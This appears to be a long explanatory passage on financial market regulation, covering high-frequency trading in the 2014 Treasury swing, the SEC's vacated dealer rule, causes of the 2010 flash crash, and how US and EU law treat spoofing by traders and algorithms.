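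Critics often say that high-frequency firms' liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much) disappears when people need it. That is about half right for October 15. PTFs sharply cut the size of their orders, and because they normally supply most of the orders near the best price, they account for most of the fall in available orders. In the 15 minutes around the swing, the orders waiting in the ten-year note were about 20% of the usual amount. A buyer of $100 million of notes, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

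But the PTFs kept quoting buy and sell prices that were close together. In Treasury futures, which are contracts to buy or sell Treasuries later, the bid-ask spread averaged 1.2 ticks that day, against 1.05 on calm days (a tick is 1/32 of a percentage point of the price). The bank-dealers, mostly traditional intermediaries with a dealer's duties, widened their spreads substantially, and for short periods they offered almost nothing for sale in the cash market. If registration kept firms in the market under stress, the bank-dealers should have kept up their quotes better than the PTFs did.

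Some PTFs' programs sold steadily to buyers as the price climbed, as a market maker should, and this probably helped keep the price from skipping whole levels. At the same time, other PTF programs bought aggressively and pushed the price further up. The staff checked these purchases algorithm by algorithm and found that most of them enlarged the buyer's existing position, so most were not market makers limiting their risk by buying back what they had just sold. The staff found no single cause for the swing.

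The evidence from ordinary days is more favorable to the new firms. By 2015 PTFs supplied the vast majority of the orders waiting on the interdealer platforms, and bid-ask spreads had stayed very low by historical standards. This fits the claim that high-frequency competition narrows spreads but doesn't prove it, because technology and the size of the bond market were also changing, and the staff had no similar market without PTFs for comparison. They also raised the possibility that better average liquidity comes with rare but severe bouts of volatility. One volatile morning is too little evidence to tell whether that tradeoff exists, or whether it would be a bad one.

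### What the SEC tried to do

The case for registering Treasury dealers rests more on past bankruptcies than on brief bouts of volatility. In the 1930s Congress exempted firms that dealt only in government debt from dealer registration, and about a dozen of them failed between 1982 and 1985. One was Drysdale Government Securities, which had $30 million in capital and a portfolio of perhaps $4 billion, according to a statement by Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the new rule (reprinted in Markets Media, 2024). A loss of less than 1% would have wiped out that capital. This was also a gap in the regulatory perimeter, and Congress responded to the failures in 1986 by closing it with a law that required such dealers to register.

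The SEC thought a similar gap had since opened, so it proposed a rule in March 2022 and adopted a narrower one in February 2024. Its 2002 guidance had listed several ways of being a dealer, including acting as a "de facto market maker", a firm that other traders look to for liquidity. The SEC accepted that a principal trading firm (PTF) might not underwrite securities, give advice, lend money or hold anyone's account, but it was concerned that some PTFs were de facto market makers without a dealer's duties. Dealers must hold more than a dollar of highly liquid assets for each dollar they owe, excluding certain subordinated debts. They must also report trades, keep records and let examiners inspect them.

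The new rule turned on the phrase "as a part of a regular business", which separates a dealer from a trader in the Act. A person whose regular pattern of trading had the effect of providing liquidity would be a dealer on meeting either of two tests:

- It regularly showed other traders both a bid and an ask for the same security, at or near the best prices available.
- It made most of its revenue from the bid-ask spread, or from the payments that trading venues offer to firms that post orders.

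Birch quotes both sides all day at the best price, so it would meet the first test. It would probably meet the second too, unless it made most of its money by betting on where prices would go. A pension fund that buys bonds one week and sells them the next would normally meet neither. The SEC had proposed two broader tests, one for firms that bought and sold similar amounts in a day and one based purely on the volume of Treasuries traded, but dropped them after investment firms complained that they would catch ordinary investing. The final tests did not apply to anyone with less than $50 million in assets, to registered investment companies such as mutual funds, or to central banks. The SEC warned that a firm could meet neither test and still be a dealer under the older guidance.

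The rule was technology-neutral and activity-based, so a firm that quoted by hand would have been a dealer on the same terms as Birch. It followed the principle of "same activity, same regulation" fairly closely. It passed by three votes to two, with Gensler and Commissioners Crenshaw and Lizárraga in favor and Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda against (SIFMA, *US Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2024).

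### Peirce's objection

Hester Peirce supported the SEC's dealer proposal in 2022, as Regulatory Compliance Watch reported in *SEC Commissioner Peirce supports dealer proposal and welcomes answers*, but by 2024 she disagreed with the SEC's answer to the question it had raised.

Peirce's main objection in her dissent was that the SEC was no longer distinguishing between firms that provide liquidity as a service and firms that supply it as a side effect of trading. Nearly every financial firm that trades its own money does so as part of a regular business, so the Act's wording alone can't separate dealers from everyone else. The SEC had therefore looked for signs that a firm was in the business of dealing rather than investing or trading. Now it was looking at whether a firm's trading had the effect of supplying liquidity. Peirce wrote that "the dealer-trader distinction becomes unintelligible"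 if that effect alone makes a firm a dealer, since anyone who posts an order supplies liquidity to whoever takes it.

She found evidence of this in the rule's own exemptions. Hardly anyone has ever thought mutual funds are dealers, and the Act's exception for traders had always kept them out of the definition. If the SEC now had to exempt them expressly, it was reading that exception too narrowly.

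Peirce also expected the rule to backfire. Because registration is expensive, firms would provide less liquidity to avoid it, and smaller ones would leave. A rule meant to address liquidity shortages in a crisis would therefore reduce liquidity before one began. Uyeda (2024), in *Statement on Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"*, added that taxpayers could pay more on the national debt. These predictions are plausible, but the rule didn't last long enough to test them. In stocks, high-frequency firms registered and kept making markets. But they gained exchange membership by registering, while a Treasury PTF would have borne similar costs and gained nothing new.

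Peirce was less convincing when she argued that regulators already had plenty of data. She listed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders in stocks and options, and TRACE, a system to which FINRA members report bond trades, including Treasuries. But CAT doesn't cover Treasuries, and an unregistered principal trading firm is not a FINRA member, so regulators depend on others to report its trades. On the other hand, the staff who studied the October 2014 swing in Treasury prices did get detailed order data from the trading platforms, including the firms' identities, and they still couldn't say what caused it. Examining the firms might have told them more about why the trading programs acted as they did.

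Peirce asked the SEC's staff, "How can a software protocol register as a dealer?" She was referring to crypto markets, where a program on a shared ledger can offer to buy and sell with no firm operating it. The SEC could identify who would have to register for a PTF's algorithm, because there is always a firm behind it, but it is much harder to say who would register for a program that nobody runs.

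### The court's answer

Three associations of private investment funds and their managers sued the SEC. In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, decided on November 21, 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the Exchange Act does not regulate trading firms without customers as dealers. Congress had let the SEC define terms in the Act only in ways consistent with the Act's provisions and purposes, and he thought the SEC's definition of a dealer was inconsistent with the Act's text, history and structure.

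The SEC had a decent textual argument. The Act defines a broker as someone who trades for others, but its definition of a dealer doesn't seem to require a customer. Judge O'Connor read the two definitions together, as describing two ways of filling customers' orders. He also stressed that Congress wrote "the business of buying and selling securities", which he took to mean the particular business that people called dealing in 1934.

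The judge's historical evidence was better. A 1930 book on Wall Street described a dealer as someone who buys from and sells to a client. Both sides relied on the same lawyer, Charles Meyer. In 1933 Meyer had written of dealers selling to and buying from customers, but a year later, in a guide to the new Act, he thought it would be fair to count a trader with no customers as a dealer if the trading was extensive enough. The SEC quoted the guide, and the judge dismissed it as speculation from after the Act had passed, although some of his own sources were from 1935 and 1936. The SEC's own record hurt its case more, because it had told courts in earlier cases that dealers stand out by seeking clients and handling their money.

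On structure, the judge pointed to requirements, such as sending customers notices and insuring their accounts, that would make little sense for a firm without customers. The SEC could reply that it had long kept special rules, such as Rule 15b9-1, for registered firms with no customer accounts.

The SEC had exempted the Federal Reserve and other central banks from the new rule. But the rule was supposed to explain what the Act already meant, and trading as an unregistered dealer is a felony. If the Fed needed the exemption, it might have been committing a crime for 90 years without anyone, including the SEC, noticing. Judge O'Connor treated this as good evidence that the SEC had misread the Act, since courts are wary when an agency claims a large new power under an old law.

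The Federal Reserve's exemption is a serious problem for the rule, and a more embarrassing example of Peirce's point about mutual funds. The best defense is that the exemption was only a precaution. The Federal Reserve trades to carry out monetary policy and does not rely on the bid-ask spread for income, so it may not have met either test. But if the SEC could not be sure that its tests excluded the Federal Reserve, a hedge fund could hardly be sure of its own status.

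The SEC asked the court to cancel the rule only for private funds if the agency lost, but the judge cancelled it for everyone. The investment funds' lawsuit therefore also freed PTFs from the rule, though they had been the SEC's main target in the Treasury market. SIFMA, whose members compete with PTFs, had told the SEC that it supported making Treasury PTFs register. A rule limited to those firms might have met less opposition, but it would still have had to overcome the court's holding about customers.

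### After the judgment

The SEC appealed on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, and then dropped the appeal, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (2025). The appeals court dismissed the case and a companion case that February at the SEC's request, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Grants SEC's Voluntary Dismissal Of Appeals In 'Dealer Rule' Cases* (2025). The court therefore never decided whether a dealer needs customers. Another appeals court had upheld SEC cases against two men as unregistered dealers in 2024, but Judge O'Connor, whose rulings don't bind judges elsewhere, read those decisions as limited to a business that resembled underwriting.

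The older guidance also survives. The law firm Schulte's *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated* advised firms to keep checking whether it makes them dealers. There is no public sign that the SEC has tried again. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlights plans on executive pay, brokers' records and crypto, but nothing on who counts as a dealer. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of CAT, the data system for stocks and options, but this would not change who has to register.

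### What each side can claim

People who trust existing duties can't cite the Treasury market as evidence that those duties work, because many of the firms there didn't have them. But they can fairly ask whether anyone was worse off as a result. Nobody has shown that an investor lost money because a principal trading firm (PTF) was unregistered, and in October 2014 PTFs kept narrower bid-ask spreads than bank-dealers did. Dealer registration might not have helped anyway, because none of the duties the SEC listed would require a firm to keep quoting. The strongest justification for registration dates from the 1980s, when the concern was that a thinly capitalized firm could fail and lose other people's money. The ten most active PTFs did 94% of PTF trading in the cash market on October 15, 2014, so the failure of one could matter a good deal.

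Stub quotes support the case for more specific rules, since a numerical limit worked there after a general duty had become a formality. The price swing of October 2014 offers weaker support, because it went through both the futures and cash markets even though they had different safeguards. Futures exchanges already had limits on order size, kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast, while the cash platforms had no circuit breakers. The event is better evidence for oversight of the whole market, since the staff had to combine records from several platforms to see who was doing what. The work took nine months, and they still couldn't identify the cause.

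Regulators could get better evidence on the harm by comparing registered and unregistered PTFs on the worst days in the Treasury market, including those of March 2020, to see which group cut its orders more and which came closer to running out of capital. The Rule 15b9-1 deadline offers a partial test of Peirce's prediction that extra regulation would drive away liquidity. Some high-frequency firms had to join FINRA by September 2024, while others already belonged. If the prediction is right, the new members should have pulled back more than the old ones. To settle the legal question, either a higher court has to rule on whether a dealer must have customers or Congress has to pass a new statute like the one in 1986.

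## The 2010 flash crash as a failure between firms

The staff who studied the Treasury swing of October 2014 found no single cause. The stock market crash of May 6, 2010 probably would not have happened without a very large sale of futures by one mutual-fund company. Nobody has shown that the seller broke a rule. The sale did so much damage because of how other firms' programs reacted, and it does little to explain the strangest prices of the day.

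### From 2:32 to 3:00

The official account is a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists its release date as September 30, 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted most of the report's summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or protect against a fall, and its price usually moves before share prices do. By 2:30 p.m., worry about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

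At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The staff didn't name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and many others identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished, and the program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In another sale at least as large within the previous year, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

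High-frequency firms bought many of the early contracts, as did arbitrageurs and investors who wanted to keep them. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency firms had soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, close to the most they normally hold.

From 2:41 through 2:44, high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 E-mini contracts, accepting whatever bids they could find. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Then, with too few buyers willing to hold the contracts, the firms began trading rapidly with one another. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, and the price fell another 1.7% in about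 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Its system pauses trading automatically when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) and push the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling as the price recovered, until about 2:51.

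Individual shares were still in trouble. Many firms that normally supplied quotes had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm with half of a deal. Some firms resumed quoting with wider spreads, and others stayed out. Brokerage firms that usually filled retail customers' orders from their own accounts sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead, where few buyers remained.

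Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Prices like one cent came from market makers' stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges canceled them that evening. An investor who sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss, because a 50% drop was too small to qualify for cancellation. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

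### How volume fed the selling

A program that sells a fixed share of volume slows down when few people are trading. This precaution works if high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume also includes trades between firms that want to get rid of the contract within seconds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone else's ordinary business is 9,100 contracts a minute and that the market traded 10,000 in the previous minute. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, or 900 contracts. If each contract goes straight to an investor who keeps it, total volume is again 10,000, and the program keeps selling 900 a minute. If fast firms pass the contracts around so that each one trades five times, those 900 contracts add 4,500 to the volume. The total rises to 13,600, so the program sells 1,224 in the next minute.

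| Contracts the program sells | Each trades once | Each trades 5 times | Each trades 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 900 | 1,224 | 2,034 |
| Minute 3 | 900 | 1,370 | 3,565 |
| Minute 4 | 900 | 1,435 | 5,632 |

If each contract the algorithm sells trades *m* times, a minute's volume is 9,100 plus 0.09 × *m* times the previous minute's volume. When *m* is below about 11 (1/0.09), the selling speeds up and then levels off. With five trades per contract, it settles at about 1,490 contracts a minute. When *m* is above about 11, the selling keeps speeding up until the order is finished or somebody stops the market. Neither Waddell & Reed nor any of the fast firms could have worked out *m* from its own records.

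The real program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in under six minutes after it, or about 7,000 a minute. It therefore sold fastest when buyers had returned and the price was rising, which suggests that the speed of selling was not the whole problem.

It is also unclear how much of the extra volume came from fast firms trading with each other. They did a little over 33% of the trading between 2:41 and 2:44, almost the same as their usual share. Their share jumped only in the last 14 seconds before the pause. The program would have sold 2,430 more contracts in response to the 27,000 they traded then, though the firms had added only about 200 to their holdings. But since the program counted volume over a full minute, most of that extra selling would have come after the pause. The feedback loop probably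 made the earlier fall worse, but it can't explain much of the final plunge.

### How good the explanations are

The joint staff blamed a combination of a nervous market, a large order that ignored price, and the reactions of other trading programs. Readers interpreted this very differently. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) carried the subheading "One big, bad trade", while Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* on the same day that "there was no one culprit". The staff had trading records and interviews with the firms, so their sequence of events is well supported, but their explanation of the causes is less certain because nobody could rerun the afternoon without the order.

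The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected to the blame falling on its customer. It pointed out that the order was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, that it accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of it went through while the market was rising. It called the order a legitimate hedge, entered in a normal way. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures fit the official ones. A share below 5% isn't surprising for a program that aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume, because that amount is a smaller share of the current minute's volume if volume is growing quickly.

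But CME compared the order with total volume, which includes all the contracts that fast firms were passing back and forth. The price depends more on how much investors want to sell compared with how much others want to buy, when both intend to hold their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, such sellers sold about 80,000 contracts on balance and such buyers bought about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's 35,000 were more than the whole difference of about 30,000. Without them, and with everyone else trading the same way, buying would have exceeded selling by about 5,000 contracts. Everyone else would not have traded exactly the same way, since some bought because the price had fallen and others sold for the same reason. Even so, this subtraction is better evidence of the order's importance than CME's 5%.

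*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the best study of the other traders. It uses records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, including the account behind each one. Kirilenko and his colleagues looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices moved.

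The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not detectably change during the fall. On May 6 and the days before, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. The slower market makers changed their pattern, keeping the contracts they had bought until after the pause while the high-frequency traders were selling theirs.

This is strong evidence that high-frequency firms did not suddenly change their behavior in the E-mini, but it doesn't show that they did no harm. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of sales that took an existing bid, but 55% of such sales just before the best bid fell. Kirilenko and colleagues think the firms were spotting price moves early and trading against slower traders' quotes before those traders could update them. Selling quickly just before a fall may matter a good deal when hardly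 any buyers are waiting, even if it matters little when there are plenty. The study also isn't fully independent support for the official account, because the joint staff relied partly on an early version of the study.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, the CFTC's complaint against another suspect, Navinder Sarao, became public, as CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) reported. Sarao traded futures from London. The government accused him of placing large E-mini sell orders that he never meant to complete, at prices somewhat above the market, so that other traders would expect a wave of selling. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he helped cause the crash.

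Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the government's theory with the E-mini's order book, recorded to the millisecond at the ten best prices on each side. They found an excess of sell orders away from the best price in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if Sarao was placing them. But on the days they sampled, such imbalances were almost no help in predicting where the price would go next. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that even if it wouldn't have, he couldn't have foreseen it. An expert for the CFTC, however, had found that these imbalances do move prices. Aldrich and colleagues also admit that some firm's program could have been monitoring exactly this signal, and that nobody can rule this out after the fact. Sarao may have contributed to the crash, but the case for that is weak, and the case that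 he was the main cause is weaker.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in SPY reached the market later and later as the crash developed, which the official account had played down. When the delay hit 90 seconds, the late reports started to be labelled as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders might sensibly have pulled out when their data stopped making sense, and returned once they could see which prices were old. Or the data might have been late simply because so many people were trading. The researchers called this finding preliminary, but it offers another possible explanation for the end of the crash besides CME's five-second pause.

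Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep an asset's price equal across markets by buying where it is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school INSEAD, reports that prices diverged across markets just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. This theory predicts that order of events. But arbitrage might also have failed because traders could already see trouble coming, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

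Another theory is that too many firms were running similar programs. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?*, simulated markets full of trading programs. They blamed strategies that respond to the same signals in similar ways, along with safety pauses that started at different times in different markets, and found no direct link to high-frequency trading itself. In their earlier simulations, a market broke down once programs that follow price trends made up somewhere between 60% and 80% of its traders. Simulations can show that a crash could happen this way, but not that the 2010 crash did. The E-mini records don't fit the simplest version of the theory very well, since the fastest intermediaries sold while the slower ones held their positions.

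### Whose duty covered the crash?

Most of the people and firms involved in the crash had legal duties, but few of those duties were closely related to what went wrong.

| Participant | Main duties | Any breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed | Act in its funds' interests; don't manipulate prices | None shown |
| High-frequency firms in the E-mini | Don't manipulate prices; no duty to keep quoting | None shown |
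| CME | Run an orderly market | None shown; the pause worked |
| Market makers in shares | Keep both a bid and an ask in the market | Not literally, because stub quotes counted |
| Brokers with retail orders | Best execution | Depends on the order |
| Sarao | Don't commit fraud or manipulate prices | Yes, though his part in the crash is doubtful |

Waddell & Reed was selling, so every drop in price cost it money, and nobody seriously suggests that it wanted prices to fall. Its funds' investors may have the best complaint, since Menkveld and Yueshen found that a crash like this can be extremely expensive for a large seller stuck in one market. But the duty to those investors does not protect an Accenture shareholder whose stop-loss order sold at half price.

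The high-frequency firms trading the E-mini had even fewer legal obligations than market makers in shares, who at least had to post a bid, however unrealistic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the E-mini had no such requirement, so a firm that had supplied quotes all morning could stop in the afternoon without breaching any duty.

A retail broker had a clearer duty, but it could argue, like Alder with Ruth's shares, that it got the best price available at that moment. If that price was a penny, a customer might reasonably ask why the broker sold at all. The broker would usually answer that the customer had left a stop-loss order, which told it to sell at any price once the share had fallen far enough.

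Each exchange had also followed rules that made sense for that exchange alone. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC staffs, describes how the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move to give buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, so some orders may have gone to venues with even fewer buyers. Just before 2:40, two exchanges used their right to stop sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, because it was responding too slowly. The staffs weren't sure that either practice made the crash worse, and some people thought the slower trading had helped.

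### Was one careless order enough?

Defenders of existing duties have a good argument in Waddell & Reed's own history. The firm had already sold this many contracts without a crash, by selling more slowly and taking the price into account. If a minimum price in one firm's program would have prevented the crash, calling it a failure of the market as a system seems an overstatement. Regulators could simply expect large sellers to take more care.

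That argument is probably right about prevention. For example, a program that stopped selling after the price fell 2% would have removed much of the pressure before the worst minute. It wouldn't have helped if the market was about to collapse anyway, which Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence doesn't rule out. But the order was careless mainly because of what other firms were doing. Waddell & Reed couldn't see how many contracts the fast firms were willing to hold, or that those firms were about to start selling. The other firms didn't know that the orders they were filling came from a seller with tens of thousands of contracts left, because the order's total size was not public, as CME noted. Selling 9% of volume was a reasonable way to avoid disturbing the market as long as the volume came from people who wanted to buy.

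The explanation that blames a single manipulator is harder to defend. The government accused Sarao of placing deceptive orders consistently, not just on May 6, and the market didn't crash on the other days. If his orders triggered the crash, something else must have made the market unusually fragile that day, so his manipulation alone doesn't explain the crash either.

The chaos in individual shares is better evidence for the between-firms gap than the more famous fall in the E-mini. It got worse after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering, and it hit Accenture, which Waddell & Reed wasn't selling. Each firm that switched off its program had a sensible reason, and regulators would normally want a firm to stop trading when it no longer trusts its prices. The joint staff pointed out that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many withdrawing together can leave a market with no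 buyers. Better controls at each firm might have made the chaos in individual shares worse if they led firms to stop sooner.

The original sale was probably a necessary cause of the crash, because the firms stopped trading in response to the fall it helped start. But that doesn't make it sufficient, and a regulator who had fixed only that order would have left the market vulnerable to another failure the next time something else alarmed the firms all at once.

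Data linking every order to the account that placed it could help distinguish between these explanations. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account was behind each trade but couldn't see orders that never traded, including any that Sarao canceled. Aldrich and colleagues could see those orders but not who had placed them. Researchers with both kinds of information could check whether particular firms sold or withdrew right after Sarao's orders appeared. If firms did so on May 6 and on his other trading days, the case against him would be much stronger. If they ignored his orders, little of that case would remain.

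To test the careless-order explanation, an investigator would need the main firms' programs, or at least their position limits and the price moves that made them stop. The investigator could then replay the afternoon without the sale, with the sale spread over five hours, and with the original sale but higher position limits at the fast firms. If only changes to the sale prevented the crash, controls at the selling firm would have been enough. If raising the other firms' limits also prevented it, blaming the sale alone would be arbitrary. The investigator would also need records of when each firm received its price data, to tell whether late reports drove buyers away.

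Aldrich and colleagues said that outside analysts had no access to the programs' specifications. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which US regulators built after the crash, doesn't cover futures, so if another crash began in E-mini futures, investigators would still have to combine two sets of records to follow it into the stock market.

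## Market abuse rules that depend on intent

Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, although nobody has shown that his orders caused the 2010 flash crash. Prosecutors didn't have to show this, because US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it, whether or not the price moves. That rule is easier to apply to a trader who knows what his fake orders are for than to a firm that tells a program to make money and lets it learn that fake orders are profitable.

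The EU's administrative ban depends mainly on what orders do to the market, so it can apply to such a program. Neither EU nor US law deals well with rival firms' programs that learn to compete less aggressively with one another, because the law on collusion requires an agreement or something close to one. Nobody yet knows whether trading programs learn these behaviors outside simulations.

### How a spoof order works

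Suppose Birch, the high-frequency firm that bought Ruth's shares, wants to buy 100 shares at $20.00. Buyers ahead of it in the queue want 500 shares at that price, and sellers are offering 500 at $20.10. Birch first offers 2,000 shares at $20.10, which it does not intend to sell, and then posts its bid. The order book now shows 2,500 shares for sale and only 600 wanted. Other traders conclude that the price is about to fall, and some hurry to sell at $20.00. Once Birch has its 100 shares, it cancels the offer to sell 2,000. It has paid $10 less than it would have at the asking price, and it can now do the same thing in reverse.

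The trick works because traders respond to a lopsided order book. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this response in Nasdaq data for April 2023. They call a book sell-heavy when the best ask has more than twice as many shares as the best bid. On their figures, traders willing to accept the best bid sold about 39 Apple shares a second when the book was sell-heavy and about 18 when it was balanced. At those rates, Birch would wait about 15 seconds for its shares instead of more than 30. However, genuine orders probably caused most of the lopsided books in the data. Traders might respond less to an order they suspected was fake.

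Market makers routinely cancel bids moments after posting them because the price has moved elsewhere, and in the order book those cancellations look the same as Birch's. Congress therefore defined the offence by the trader's state of mind. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures markets and describes it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC added that recklessness is not enough. For shares, the SEC and prosecutors rely on older bans on fraud and manipulation. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, explains that manipulation law also requires deliberate misconduct.

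### When a program's design shows intent

In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person a jury convicted under the new ban. Coscia, who ran a small futures firm called Panther Energy Trading, had hired a programmer in 2011 to write two trading programs. Each placed a small order on one side of the order book and large orders on the other. The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if the small order traded or somebody began to fill a large one. It then repeated the pattern with the sides reversed. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 in *United States v. Coscia*.

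Coscia argued that he was willing to trade on every order. He also pointed out that traders lawfully use self-cancelling orders, such as "fill-or-kill" orders, which disappear unless filled at once. The court replied that a trader who places such an order wants it to trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange fit that description, showing that about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

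Automation made Coscia's intent easier to prove. A floor trader who cancels an order can say that he changed his mind, but Coscia had decided when to cancel before he placed any orders. His instructions to the programmer recorded the plan, and the program carried it out too many times to be an accident.

The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar failed even though the prosecutors had the code. Thakkar's software company had written a tool for Sarao that kept an order at the back of the queue. Whenever another trader's order joined at the same price, the tool slightly changed the size of Sarao's order, which sent it to the back again. An order at the back rarely trades, which is useful to a spoofer. The Justice Department charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At the 2019 trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge because the evidence didn't show that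 the two men had agreed to anything unlawful. The jury couldn't reach a verdict on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Thakkar's company later settled a civil case with the CFTC.

Coscia wanted the deception, commissioned the program and ran it himself, so prosecutors had to prove only one person's state of mind. In Sarao's case, Sarao had the plan and Thakkar wrote the software. The code showed what the tool did to an order, but not what Thakkar knew about why Sarao wanted it. If a program learns to spoof from its own trading, an investigator may find that nobody planned the spoofing.

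### The EU's ban on misleading effects

The EU Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016. Under its main test, an order or trade is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The regulation mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, but the same test applies to manual trading. Another part of the definition covers deception and "fictitious" devices, and that part is hard to apply without asking about purpose. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

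A separate directive requires most member states to make market manipulation a crime, with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years, but only when the case is serious and the offender acted intentionally. So if Birch's program had learned to post the fake offer by itself, the regulator could fine Birch, but a prosecutor would have great difficulty sending anyone to prison. That seems reasonable, since prison is a harsh penalty for someone who neither wanted nor knew about the conduct.

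| Situation | US spoofing ban | EU administrative ban | EU criminal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader designs a program to spoof | Applies | Applies | Applies in serious cases |
| A supplier writes a tool and its client spoofs | Client yes; supplier only if it knew | Client yes; supplier unclear | Client yes; supplier only if it knew |
| A firm sees its program spoofing and leaves it running | Probably applies | Applies | Probably applies in serious cases |
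| A program learns to spoof and nobody notices | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if the signal was misleading | Doesn't apply |

The effects test mostly solves the problem of proving intent for fines, but purpose still matters in part when deciding whether an order was "misleading". Birch's offer of 2,000 shares was open to anyone, and it misled other traders only because Birch would have cancelled it before they could buy. To show this, an investigator must find out what the program would have done in other conditions, for instance by running it again and checking whether it ever lets a large order trade. This is easier than working out what a human trader intended, if the firm has kept the version of the program that placed the order.

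Cartea and colleagues found a case that neither law clearly covers. Their model program sometimes places a large order on one side of the book because a fill would suit its strategy. The order has already drawn traders to the other side, so the shares can probably be resold quickly. A human who did this knowingly might not be spoofing under the US definition, because he would be willing to let the order trade. Under the EU test, the order still tilts the book, but it is hard to call the order false if the firm would honour it.

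A wider ban might catch more honest trading. Waddell & Reed really wanted to sell its futures in 2010, yet it pushed the price to what many people would call an abnormal level. A market maker that cancels all its bids when bad news arrives has shown demand that disappears just when sellers need it. The regulation's main defence requires a trader to show both a legitimate reason and conformity with an "accepted market practice", and EU regulators have formally accepted very few such practices. Ordinary traders therefore depend on regulators to interpret "misleading" and "artificial" sensibly.

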